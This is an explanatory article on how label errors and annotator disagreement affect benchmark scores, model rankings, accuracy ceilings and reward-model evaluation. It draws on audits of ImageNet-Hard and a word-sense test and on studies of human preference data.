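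Suppose D_b is 8% and D_w is 6%, so the better model's true lead is two points. If 80% of the labels are right in the D_b group and 95% in the D_w group, the measured gap is 0.6 × 8 − 0.9 × 6 = −0.6 points, and the worse model comes out ahead. If all the other labels are right, only 1.9% of the test labels are wrong, so even a low error rate can reverse a ranking when the errors fall on the items that separate the models.

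Without independence, a fraction e of wrong labels can shift each model's score by up to e in either direction, so the gap between two models can be off by up to 2e. With 6% wrong labels, a measured lead must exceed 12 points to guarantee that the leading model is more accurate. Few models at the top of a leaderboard are that far apart. This threshold allows for the worst case, which is rare, but Northcutt and colleagues found reversed rankings among real image classifiers.

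### What the theory says about choosing the best model

*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves that a perfect classifier has the highest expected measured accuracy, 1 − e, where e is the share of test labels that are wrong. It also proves that any classifier whose score approaches this maximum approaches perfection. Neither result requires errors to be equally common in every class.

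The theorem has three conditions. First, the chance of a mislabelling depends only on the item's true class, an assumption confident learning also makes. Second, for every true class, annotators give the right label more often than any single wrong one. With many classes this condition is quite weak, since a class with only 40% right labels could meet it. Third, the classifiers under consideration include a perfect one.

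Chen and colleagues also bound how far a classifier can be from perfect:

1 − A ≤ (M_max − M) / d

Here M_max is the perfect classifier's expected score, and d is the smallest margin, across all classes, by which annotators choose the right label more often than any one wrong label. If annotators label every class correctly at least 90% of the time and choose no wrong label more than 8% of the time, d is at least 0.82. A classifier that scores one point below M_max is then wrong on at most 1.2% of items. With two classes that have the same label error rate e, d is 1 − 2e and the bound becomes exact, which gives the earlier formula for A.

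The theorem identifies the best possible model but doesn't rank imperfect ones, even when all its conditions hold. For example, a test might be half dogs and half coyotes, with annotators who label every dog correctly but call 40% of the coyotes dogs. Model X mistakes 10% of the dogs for coyotes and is otherwise perfect, so its corrected accuracy is 95%. Model Y mistakes 20% of the coyotes for dogs and is otherwise perfect, so its corrected accuracy is 90%. But X's measured accuracy is 75% and Y's is 78%, because Y gets credit when its mistakes match the annotators'. A perfect model would still score highest, at 80%.

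A noisy test is often good enough for choosing between versions of one model. Chen and colleagues trained a network on Clothing1M, a million photographs of clothes with naturally occurring label errors, and kept the version that scored highest on 14,000 images with equally unreliable labels. That version scored 69.1% on a clean test set, compared with 69.0% for the version chosen using clean labels. However, these versions came from the same network at different points in training, so they probably made many of the same mistakes. Two audits from 2026 provide evidence on whether the ranking also holds between models built in different ways.

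### Re-scoring ImageNet-Hard

ImageNet-Hard is a set of 10,980 images meant to challenge strong classifiers. Its builders kept images that CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, got wrong in all 324 zoomed crops. Such a filter can also select mislabelled images, because a wrong label makes a model fail as reliably as a hard image does. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, using a relabelling in which people had boxed and named every noticeable object. By that standard, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong overall, but 61% are wrong among the images where all 66 classifiers disagreed with the original label. These figures imply that all 66 disagreed with the label on about a fifth of the mislabelled images, compared with fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

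About half of ImageNet-Hard comes from ImageNet. Guo traced 5,646 of these images to their originals and found that 32% of those with a clear annotation had no correct answer among the ones the benchmark accepts. With so many wrong labels, the guarantee |M − A| ≤ e permits enormous changes in a score. Guo re-scored 103 models in several ways, and the best model's gain varied greatly:

| Images | Answers accepted | Best model's gain |
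|---|---|---|
| Sample of 598 from the whole benchmark | the original ones, plus the class that two AI judges both named | 10.5 points |
| ImageNet half | the original ones, plus the classes people found | 8.0 points (62.5% to 70.5%) |
| ImageNet half, 4,767 images showing an ImageNet class | only the classes people found | 1.0 point (64.3% to 65.3%) |

The 10.5-point gain stands out, but it is the least informative figure about label errors. Lenient scoring, used in the first two rows, accepts more answers without rejecting any that counted before, so it can never lower a score. A model that matched a wrong label keeps its credit. The strict scoring in the last row removes that credit, and the gain shrinks to 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 2.2).

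The small net change is the difference between two large ones. Under strict scoring, the best model gained credit for 26% of its original errors, worth about 9 points, and lost credit for 13% of its original successes, worth about 8. It had matched more than a third of the wrong labels on these images. If its errors had been spread at random over 1,000 classes, it would have matched almost none. The measured accuracy of 64.3% was therefore nearly right, even though the original labels led to the wrong score on roughly one image in six. Some of the labels counted as wrong may be right, since the relabelling that Guo used and an earlier one agree on whether the original label is correct for only 86% of ImageNet's images.

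The ranking changed little after correction. Guo compared the original and corrected orders using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It was 0.90 on the 598-image sample, so about 95% of pairs kept their order, and 0.93 under strict scoring. Models in the top ten moved by at most two places, though that matters to someone choosing between the second and fourth models. These results support the reply that noisy tests still rank models correctly, but the 103 models vary widely in strength, so many pairs would keep their order under any plausible correction.

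Comparisons across tests are less reliable. Guo also calculated effective robustness, or how far a model's accuracy on a hard test exceeds what its accuracy on an ordinary test would predict. For 22 models that match images with text, correcting the labels raised the average on ImageNet-Hard from −3.7 points to +2.1. On the half with human corrections, it rose from −12.5 to −8.4 but stayed negative. The change of sign therefore depends partly on the AI judges, but in both cases the models looked less robust with the original labels than with the corrected ones.

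### Re-scoring a test of word senses

The second audit compares a wider variety of systems on word-sense disambiguation, the task of picking which dictionary sense a word has in a given sentence. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) started with 4,917 test items whose labels another team had corrected in 2022. They ran eight variants of GPT-5.5 on all of them and flagged the 363 items on which at least six variants disagreed with the recorded label.

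Three professional lexicographers then reviewed each flagged item separately. They didn't know which sense was the recorded one or which the models preferred, though the interface highlighted the senses that either source had proposed. A sense became the new label if at least two of the three chose it. The review changed 211 labels, confirmed 96 and removed 56 items that had no majority or no usable answer, which left 4,861 items. In the sentence "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth", the recorded sense of "study" was the activity of inspecting something, but all three lexicographers chose the sense meaning a written report.

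Philippov and colleagues kept each system's answers fixed and scored them against the original labels, the 2022 correction and their own. These are seven of the eleven systems:

| System | Original labels | 2022 correction | 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.2% | 88.1% | 90.7% |
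| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |
| ConSeC | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| BEM | 76.6% | 79.3% | 79.7% |

The last three are specialised systems trained on text with human sense labels. SANDWiCH ranked first of the eleven systems on the original labels but sixth on the corrected ones, behind five general language models. Its score fell, while every other system's rose. Of the 55 pairs of systems, 8 changed order between the first column and the last, a much larger share than on ImageNet-Hard.

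Correcting 211 of the 4,861 labels can change a model's score by at most 4.3 points. GPT-5.5 rose by 3.8 because it gained 190 items and lost 5; it was wrong under both sets of labels on the other 16. ConSeC rose less, gaining 113 items and losing 79, because it had matched 79 of the 211 wrong labels. It was wrong on 46% of these 211 items, compared with 15% of all items. ConSeC and the annotators made mistakes on the same items far too often for the independence formula to apply. The models tested on ImageNet-Hard also matched wrong labels, but they are all image classifiers and may have done so at similar rates, which would leave their ranking mostly unchanged.

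GPT-5.5's result of 190 items gained and 5 lost should be discounted heavily, because most GPT-5.5 variants had already disputed the label on every item that was relabelled. A correction could therefore hardly go against the model. The lexicographers never saw the wrong labels that GPT-5.5 had accepted. Philippov and colleagues acknowledge this bias and offer Claude Fable 5 as a partial check. It came out after the flagging and had no influence on it, yet it gained 177 items and lost 17. SANDWiCH had already fallen to sixth place with the 2022 correction, so its fall doesn't depend on the flagging either.

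Philippov and colleagues also looked for errors among the 4,554 labels that nobody had reviewed. They found only 16 cases where five other families of language models all gave a different answer from the label. This count leaves out any wrong label that at least one of the five families matched. If GPT-5.5 also matched any of those labels, its 95.6% score is slightly too high.

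## Does disagreement between annotators limit how accurate a model can be?

Disagreement between annotators limits a model's measured accuracy, but the limit is usually higher than the rate at which the annotators agree. How much higher depends on how the disagreement is spread over the items, and on whether each test label records one person's choice or a majority vote. Many researchers treat the agreement rate itself as the limit. If two annotators agree on 73% of preference pairs, they conclude that no model can match the annotators' labels more than 73% of the time. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) lists journal articles, university lectures and textbook authors' slides that make this claim.

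### Why a model can beat the agreement rate

Suppose 70% of annotators would choose response A in a preference pair. Two random annotators both choose A with probability 0.49 and both choose B with probability 0.09, so they agree 58% of the time. A model that always chooses A matches a random annotator 70% of the time, more often than a second annotator would, because it never gives the minority answer.

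To extend this to a whole test, let p(x) be the chance that a random annotator picks the first option on item x, and assume that annotators choose independently once the item is fixed. The agreement rate a and the accuracy ceiling c against one annotator's label are

a = E[p² + (1 − p)²]

c = E[max(p, 1 − p)]

where E means the average over all items. Write q for the larger of p and 1 − p. On a single item, agreement is q × q + (1 − q) × (1 − q), and the ceiling q can be written as q × q + (1 − q) × q. Since 1 − q is never larger than q, agreement never exceeds the ceiling on any item, and so a ≤ c. The two are equal on an item only if annotators are unanimous or split exactly in half.

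The ceiling also can't be arbitrarily far above the agreement rate. Let s = 2q − 1 be the majority's lead, which is 0.4 for a 70 to 30 split. Agreement on the item is then (1 + s²)/2 and the ceiling is (1 + s)/2. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so the average lead is at most √(2a − 1). Together, the two results give

a ≤ c ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

With an agreement rate of 73%, the ceiling on a model's accuracy lies between 73% and about 84%. It is 73% if annotators are unanimous on 46% of the pairs and split evenly on the other 54%. It is about 84% if annotators split 84 to 16 on every pair. A score of 80% would be impossible in the first case and about four points below the ceiling in the second.

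The upper bound restates a 1967 result by Thomas Cover and Peter Hart about the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new item the label of the most similar training item. With unlimited training data, the most similar item is practically identical to the new one, so its label is like a second annotator's label for the same item. The rule's error rate is therefore 1 − a. Cover and Hart proved that, with two classes, this error rate is at most 2R(1 − R), where R is the error floor. Replacing R with 1 − c and solving for c gives the upper bound.

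### Why two or three labels per item do not settle the question

Where the ceiling falls within this range depends on how ambiguity varies from item to item. If the left-right order of the responses is random, "left" and "right" are equally common overall, so the only useful number from two labels per pair is the agreement rate.

A third label seems to help, because it shows how often three annotators are unanimous. But p² + (1 − p)² equals 1 − 2p(1 − p), and the chance of three matching labels, p³ + (1 − p)³, equals 1 − 3p(1 − p). Both depend only on the average of p(1 − p), so the share of unanimous triples is always (3a − 1)/2 and adds nothing to the agreement rate. The two extreme cases only come apart with a fourth label:

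| | 46% unanimous, 54% coin flips | All pairs split 84 to 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Two labels match | 73% | 73% |
| Three labels all match | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| Four labels split two against two | 20% | 11% |
| Ceiling against one annotator's label | 73% | 84% |

If the options have fixed meanings, such as "offensive" and "harmless", three labels can narrow the range somewhat, because the overall frequency of each label is then informative too.

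A model's score can also narrow the range of possible ceilings. If a model matches 80% of single-annotator labels on a large set of fresh pairs, the ceiling must be at least about 80%. A low score doesn't lower the upper end of the range, because the model may be poor.

### Simulated and real models above the agreement rate

Richie and colleagues tested the claim in simulations where they knew exactly how the annotators behaved. Each item was a single number x, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and each annotator labelled it positive with probability 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Two annotators each labelled half of the 1,000 training items, and both labelled all 100 test items. The researchers then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on the training labels. They repeated this 100 times.

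They measured agreement with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of items marked positive that the other labels also mark positive) and recall (the share of the other labels' positive items that are also marked positive). The model averaged 0.67 against the annotators, who averaged 0.58 against each other. The corresponding kappas were about 0.35 and 0.16. The formulas above predict this result, giving an agreement rate of about 59% and a ceiling of about 68% for this set-up. The model had enough data to come close to that ceiling.

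Both annotators followed the same rule, so the simulation also describes one person who labels the test twice. A model can therefore agree with someone more often than that person agrees with their own earlier answers.

A second experiment made the annotators more realistic. They could differ in how readily they chose the positive class, be more consistent, and use a second variable that the model never saw. Across 27 combinations of these settings, a model that always gave its more probable answer beat the annotators' agreement in 26. In the one exception, the annotators were highly consistent, had the same threshold for choosing the positive class, and relied heavily on the hidden variable. When the model instead drew its answers at random from its own probabilities, as the annotators did, it lost in 7. Richie and colleagues chose the range of settings themselves, so these counts don't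 show how often real models beat annotators.

The inequality a ≤ c depends on the annotators' choices being independent given what the model sees. If annotators use information that the model lacks, this condition fails, and they can agree with each other more often than any model without that information could agree with them. For example, annotators might judge two web pages in a browser while the model receives only the text.

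Systematic differences between annotators have the opposite effect. Suppose one annotator picks the first option with probability p + d and a second annotator picks it with probability p − d. Their agreement on that item is 2d² lower than if both picked it with probability p. A model that learns the average still loses accuracy because each person's labels vary, but it is closer to both annotators than they are to each other. In the simulations, the model's advantage grew as the difference between the annotators' thresholds increased.

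Real systems have also beaten the agreement rate. In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), Boguslav and Cohen found 20 such systems in six papers, with tasks ranging from finding medical terms in clinical notes to detecting deception. They also asked a professional literature search service for evidence that agreement is an upper limit, and neither they nor the service found any.

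Twenty counterexamples refute a universal claim, but they don't show how common such systems are. The comparison can also be unfair, because researchers often report annotators' agreement as kappa and a model's performance as F1. Kappa is lower than raw agreement whenever some agreement is due to chance, so a model may appear to beat annotators only because the measures differ. Boguslav and Cohen reply that in tasks such as marking phrases in a text, chance agreement is close to zero and the two measures are nearly equal. This doesn't hold for preference pairs, where chance agreement is about 50%.

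The belief that annotator disagreement limits a model's accuracy probably persists because agreement does predict performance. Across the 100 runs of the first simulation, the correlation between the annotators' agreement and the model's score was 0.48. Many older models also scored below the agreement rate because they lacked information that people used.

Treating annotator agreement as a limit on accuracy can lead researchers to replace datasets that may still be useful. Richie and colleagues describe how Felix Hill and two colleagues collected SimLex-999, a new set of human judgements of word similarity, in 2015, partly because models had already reached the agreement rate on existing datasets. If that rate was not the limit, the older datasets could still have shown which models were better.

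### Majority votes raise the ceiling

These bounds all assume that the recorded label is one annotator's choice. Many test builders instead collect several labels for each item and record the majority. A majority label is easier to predict because voting cancels some of the random variation between annotators. If 84% of annotators prefer response A, a single label is "A" 84% of the time, and the majority of three is "A" about 93% of the time.

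For a majority of three, the ceiling on an item is the chance that at least two of the three choose the more popular option:

q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

Averaging this over the items gives the ceiling for the test. For a fixed agreement rate, it is again lowest when the items are a mixture of unanimous cases and coin flips, and highest when all are equally ambiguous. With 73% agreement, the possible range is as follows:

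| Recorded label | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator's choice | 73% | 84% |
| Majority of three | 73% | 93% |
| Majority of five | 73% | 97% |

The lowest ceiling doesn't move because when people are evenly split on a pair, the majority vote is random however large the panel is. In practice, few pairs are likely to be exactly balanced. If 55% of people prefer one response, a large enough panel will nearly always choose it, so the ceiling approaches 100% as the panel grows. The people, the pairs and the amount of disagreement are the same in every row of the table, but a model's highest possible score differs by up to 13 points.

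### A claimed ceiling for research reports

The difference between single labels and majority votes affects a claim in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, by Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026). They trained a language model to write a scoring scheme, or rubric, for any research question. Another language model uses the rubric to score reports that answer the question. To test the rubrics, they checked how often the report that experts preferred got the higher score.

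The preferences came from 16 experts with at least a master's degree, who compared 5,651 pairs of reports. Three experts judged each pair independently. Any two agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since 57.8% unanimity among three people implies 71.9% agreement between any two, but the difference is too small to matter here. The best rubric writer ranked the reports as the experts did on 65.68% of the held-out pairs.

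Lv and colleagues call the agreement rate "a practical upper bound" for any model trained on these labels. They conclude that most of the remaining error comes from genuinely ambiguous pairs, not from the model's limited capacity.

If each test label were one expert's choice, an agreement rate of 71.4% would allow an accuracy ceiling of up to 83%. But each label is a majority vote, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 71% to about 92%. The agreement rate therefore doesn't show how much of the model's 34.3% error rate comes from annotator disagreement. At the lower ceiling, the lowest possible error rate would be 28.6%, or 83% of the model's error. At the higher ceiling, it would be about 8%, or less than a quarter of the model's error.

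The three experts split two to one on 42.2% of the pairs and agreed on the rest. If the model did no better than a coin flip on the split pairs, they would account for 21.1 of its 34.3 percentage points of error. The other 13.2 points, or 38% of the error, would come from pairs on which all three experts agreed. That share would be higher if the model did better than chance on the split pairs. These figures assume that the test set, a tenth of the data, has about the same share of split pairs as the whole.

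Some unanimous pairs are ambiguous too, because three people who choose at random will all agree a quarter of the time. But even if all the disagreement came from annotators choosing at random, the best possible predictor would match about 87% of the unanimous labels. The model matched at most 77%, unless it did worse than chance on the split pairs, so it could still improve a good deal on the clearer cases.

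This dataset probably contains many close calls, because Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each question to make the comparisons hard. The experts also agreed less about some topics than others, with kappas from about 0.35 for the arts to 0.50 for law. If all pairs within a topic were equally ambiguous, these differences between topics would lower the highest possible ceiling by less than a point, so they hardly narrow the range of possible ceilings. The ceiling depends more on how much ambiguity varies among pairs on the same topic, which cannot be measured with three labels per pair.

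A fairer human benchmark than the agreement rate is how often a fourth expert would match the majority of the other three, which would be between 71% and 78% of the time. An expert who took part in the vote would match it 86% of the time, because their own choice helps to decide the result. The model scores lower than a fourth expert would, but we don't know how far it is from the best possible score.

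### Estimating the error floor from the labels

With more labels per item, researchers can try to estimate the accuracy ceiling directly. In *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) calculate the error floor for two classes as the average of min(p, 1 − p), where p is the probability that an item belongs to the first class. If annotators split 90 to 10 on one item, 60 to 40 on another and 100 to 0 on a third, the floor is (10% + 40% + 0%)/3, or about 17%. The calculation doesn't require the items themselves or a trained model. With exact values of p for 10,000 items, the estimate is within 0.7 percentage points of the true floor with 95% probability.

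Exact values of p are rarely available, so researchers use the share of annotators who chose each option. This makes the estimated floor too low on average. Suppose annotators are equally likely to choose either of two options for an item, so the true floor is 50%. A single label can't show disagreement, so the estimated floor is always 0%. Two annotators agree half the time, so the estimate is equally likely to be 0% or 50% and averages 25%. The average estimate rises to 31% with five labels and 44% with fifty.

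At an agreement rate of 73%, two labels per pair give an average estimate of 13.5% for the minimum error rate, which is half the 27% disagreement rate. Three labels give the same estimate, because 40.5% of triples are split and each of those counts as one third. Both estimates put the accuracy ceiling at 86.5%, which is higher than the 84% that the agreement rate allows. A researcher who used this method would underestimate how close a model is to the best possible score.

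*Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that this method never overestimates the floor on average, provided that the labels are independent draws from the process of interest. It also shows that ten times as many labels reduce the bias roughly tenfold on items with a clear majority, but only about threefold on items near a tie. For 10,000 items with 50 labels each, the guarantee in the earlier paper allowed a bias of up to 56 points, which is uninformative because the floor can't exceed 50%. The new proof limits the bias to 18 points for any dataset, and to much less if most items have a clear majority.

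### A model below the estimated floor

An estimate of the error floor can also be too high if the annotators worked under different conditions from the people who produced the test labels. Ishida and colleagues found this with CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each test image in CIFAR-10. They grouped the ten classes into two in four different ways, such as animals versus artefacts, and estimated the floor for each. In all four cases, a Vision Transformer image classifier had a lower error rate than the estimated floor, which should be impossible if the estimates are correct.

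They first suspected that the model scored too well because it had overfitted to the test set. They tried one version of the test that left out images also found in the training data, and another with entirely new images. The model's error rose but stayed below the floor.

The more likely explanation is that the two sets of labels come from different tasks. CIFAR-10's builders searched the web for images of a named object, shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels, and asked people to remove the wrong ones. The CIFAR-10H annotators saw only the shrunken image and had to choose among all ten classes. They were less certain, so their labels gave a higher error floor than the original test labels would. When Ishida and colleagues scored the Vision Transformer against labels drawn at random from CIFAR-10H, its error rose to the estimated floor or slightly above it.

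A model may therefore appear to exceed the ceiling because the labels used to estimate the ceiling don't match the test labels, rather than because the model has overfitted or has superhuman skill. Conversely, the estimated ceiling will be too high if careful experts produced the labels used to estimate it but hurried crowdworkers produced the test labels.

### Why calibration is not enough

Ushio and colleagues try to correct such mismatches by adjusting the probabilities before computing the floor. A natural requirement is that the probabilities be calibrated, meaning that 70% of all items given a 70% chance of being in the first class belong to it. However, even calibrated probabilities can give a completely wrong floor.

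Perfectly calibrated probabilities can still overestimate the error floor. Suppose that annotators are unanimous on every preference pair, and that the left-hand response wins half the time because the order is random. Someone who knows nothing about the responses gives "left" a 50% chance on every pair. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated, since "left" is the label on half the pairs. The average of min(p, 1 − p) is 50%, but the true floor is zero. Ushio and colleagues give the same example with two equally common classes that never overlap. Calibration means that probabilities are right on average among items assigned the same probability, but those items can include clear cases with opposite labels.

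Their solution, isotonic calibration, also uses the order of the probabilities. It needs one ordinary label per item from the process that produced the test labels. The method sorts the items by their original probabilities, then finds the new probabilities that fit the labels best without decreasing along the list. For example, four items might have probabilities of 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, with labels 0, 1, 0 and 1. The second and third labels are in the wrong order, so the method averages them, which gives 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The estimated floor falls from 37.5% to 25%. Four items are far too few for a real estimate, but with enough data the estimate approaches the true floor, provided the original probabilities rank the items correctly.

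This condition is weaker than requiring the probabilities to be right, and it suits CIFAR-10H fairly well. Shrinking an image probably makes annotators less sure without changing which images look most like animals. The condition is harder to defend if two groups of annotators value different things. For example, if one group prefers short answers and the other thorough ones, they may rank the pairs in a different order, and isotonic calibration cannot correct the order.

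On CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, calibration brought the estimates much closer to the error rates of trained classifiers. But an alternative method, which sorts the probabilities into 25 bins, gave a floor for Fashion-MNIST well above the error of an actual classifier. Ushio and colleagues also compared methods by adding known amounts of label noise and checking whether the estimated floor rose as it should. Isotonic calibration was among the best on most datasets, though this check cannot determine the true floor of the original data.

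### How much of one classifier's error is unavoidable?

Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, shows how much the choice of method can matter when labels are scarce. The main dataset, GoEmotions, contains short texts labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral" by an average of 3.4 annotators per text. Inoshita merged the emotions into seven groups, and in a separate analysis into four. On the seven groups, a widely used public classifier disagreed with a random annotator's label 38.8% of the time. Inoshita asked what share of this error no classifier could avoid.

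Inoshita divided each text's annotators into two groups, using one to estimate the floor and the other to score the classifier. Using the same labels for both would be circular, because a predictor built from those labels would reflect each annotator's random mistakes and would appear to do better than any real classifier could.

Several methods then estimated the floor from the labels. The simplest uses each text's label shares without adjustment, which makes the floor too low. Another, empirical Bayes, estimates typical splits from all the texts and adjusts each text's shares accordingly. A third, NSB, named after its three inventors, is a statistical correction designed for very small samples, and Inoshita uses it as the high end of the range. Each method can be combined with a step that tries to remove careless answers by assuming that every annotator sometimes picks a label regardless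 of the text.

The estimated unavoidable share of the classifier's error varied enormously:

| Method | Unavoidable share of the error |
|---|---|
| Label shares at face value, careless answers removed | 0.38 |
| Label shares at face value | about 0.52 |
| Empirical Bayes or NSB | 0.90 to 1.03 |

The first row suggests that a better classifier could remove up to 62% of the error, and the last that hardly any improvement is possible. A value above 1 would mean that the classifier's error was below the floor, which Inoshita treats as a warning that the floor is too high or that the labels have leaked into training.

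Inoshita therefore accepts a claim only if it holds under the most cautious method and across different settings. The lowest estimate of the share of error that is unavoidable was about 34% in these checks, and the only claim that met the standard was that this share is at least about 33%. The same pattern appeared on two other tests. For offensive language, the most cautious method gave 41% and empirical Bayes gave 64%. For irony, they gave 36% and 67%.

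The 33% figure is probably too cautious for measured accuracy. If the recorded label is one annotator's choice, a classifier cannot predict that person's random slips any better than their honest differences of opinion, so both belong in the error floor. Removing the slips makes sense when estimating how much of the disagreement reflects real ambiguity in the texts.

Inoshita is less cautious in an appendix that compares five classifiers. A larger model made about as many errors as each of three smaller ones, and Inoshita concludes that the smaller models "already sit at the reachability ceiling". That conclusion holds only under the methods that give a share near 1. The similar scores are also weak evidence of a ceiling, because all four models were trained on GoEmotions and may share its gaps.

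More labels per item would narrow the range between the lowest and highest estimates of the floor. That range was about 5 points on BRIGHTER, another emotion dataset, which has an average of 8.5 annotators per text, compared with 10 on the four-group version of GoEmotions. Dorner and Hardt recommend collecting one label per item for ranking models, but single labels don't show how much annotators disagree, so they can't be used to estimate how high a perfect model would score.

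## How well do people agree about AI responses, and how accurate can reward models be?

According to most published figures, two people comparing the same pair of AI responses pick the same one 63% to 77% of the time. Such agreement rates limit how accurate a reward model can be, but they give a range for its maximum accuracy only if they describe the people who labeled the test data. Several common comparisons use agreement rates from other people.

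### Agreement rates in preference data

The agreement rates that people quote most often are old. For *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts. The researchers agreed with each other on 73% (±4 points) of pairs of summaries and with their hired labellers on 77% (±2 points), a difference that could be due to chance. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The labellers who produced its training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who produced none of it agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

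The lowest figure comes from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The models that wrote all these responses are long obsolete, and people may agree more or less often about the output of current ones.

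Agreement rates are similar in later datasets. In Quan's *DMoERM* (2024), two annotators judged each item in a set of mostly Chinese conversations and agreed 74% of the time on average. The experts who compared research reports for Lv and colleagues (2026) agreed 71.4% of the time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels behind two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose builders had released only combined labels. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, used 155,577 votes from Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers to their own prompts.

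| Data | Whose choices | Form of answer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | two researchers | one winner | 73% |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | a researcher and a hired labeller | one winner | 77% |
| HH-RLHF, 2022 | a researcher and a crowdworker | one winner | 63% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | two labellers who produced training data | ranking, ties allowed | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | two labellers who produced none | ranking, ties allowed | 77.3% |
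| Quan's conversations, 2024 | two annotators | ranking | 74% |
| MultiPref, 2025 analysis | two of four annotators | five-point scale with a tie in the middle | weighted kappa 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2, 2025 analysis | two of three to five annotators | a score for each response, equal scores count as a tie | weighted kappa 0.39 |
| Research reports, 2026 | two experts | one winner | 71.4% |
| Arena, 2026 | a language model and one user | one winner, ties left out | 68.1% |

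The treatment of ties can change an agreement rate by more than the differences in this table. Suppose two people judge 100 pairs and may answer "tie". Both name a winner on 70 pairs, and they name the same one on 56 of those. Both say "tie" on 6 pairs, and only one of them does on the other 24. They agree on 62% of the pairs if "tie" counts as an answer like any other, and on 80% if the researcher drops every pair that either person called a tie.

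The two weighted kappas cannot be converted into agreement rates. A quadratic weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two answers. On MultiPref's scale, a slight preference and a tie are one step apart, for a penalty of 1, while strong preferences for opposite responses are four steps apart, for a penalty of 16. A kappa of 0.27 means that the total penalty was 27% lower than chance would produce, and many different patterns of answers could produce that value. HelpSteer2's figure also depends on which pairs are included. The dataset's original release left out samples with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues put them back.

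For the Arena figure, Driss and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to pick the better response in each pair, and it matched the user's vote 68.1% of the time. Each pair has only one vote, so nobody knows how often a second user would have agreed. But the highest possible accuracy on these pairs is at least about 68%, because a model has reached that accuracy.

### Why annotators disagree

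Zhang and colleagues counted a pair of responses as contested if at least one annotator preferred the first, at least one preferred the second, and at least one of these preferences was strong. They found that 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's were contested. These shares don't measure how often two annotators disagree. If three annotators choose A and one chooses B, the pair can be contested even though half of the six possible pairings of annotators agree. A pair is also more likely to be contested when more annotators rate it.

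To find out why people disagreed, the researchers read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then separately labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to check whether they assigned the same causes. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
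| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Factual mistakes and other errors | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal because the model says it is unable | 4% | 4% |

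One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discussed the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other used 53 words to say that it depends on the person. Another user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response, the model described itself as a robust and scalable server, and in the other it printed the command prompt that a real server would show. A sensible person could choose either response in both cases.

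Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. The direction is plausible, but the shares are rough estimates. With 50 to 100 pairs per dataset, a share of 38% could be off by ten points or more. The three researchers also agreed only moderately on the causes, with kappas just under 0.6 when the whole set of causes had to match.

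A more serious problem is that they inferred the causes of disagreement from the responses. Many pairs of responses differ in length, including pairs on which everyone agrees, so a difference in length does not show that length caused a disagreement. An annotator may have clicked the wrong button. Weber-Genzel and colleagues avoided this problem by having annotators explain their labels and later judge the explanations, but they studied pairs of sentences, not AI responses.

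Some disagreement also depends on how researchers ask the question. Quan had three annotators judge 200 pairs of creative texts, divided into two groups. For one group of pairs, they only ranked the two texts. For the other, they first scored each text on five aspects: how well it fitted the request, expressiveness, readability, richness of content and logic. They agreed more often on the overall winner when they scored the texts first, and agreed even more on the individual aspects. This suggests that people often see the same strengths and weaknesses but weigh them differently. However, the annotators all had the same list of aspects, so part of the increase may come from them ignoring reasons that were not on it.

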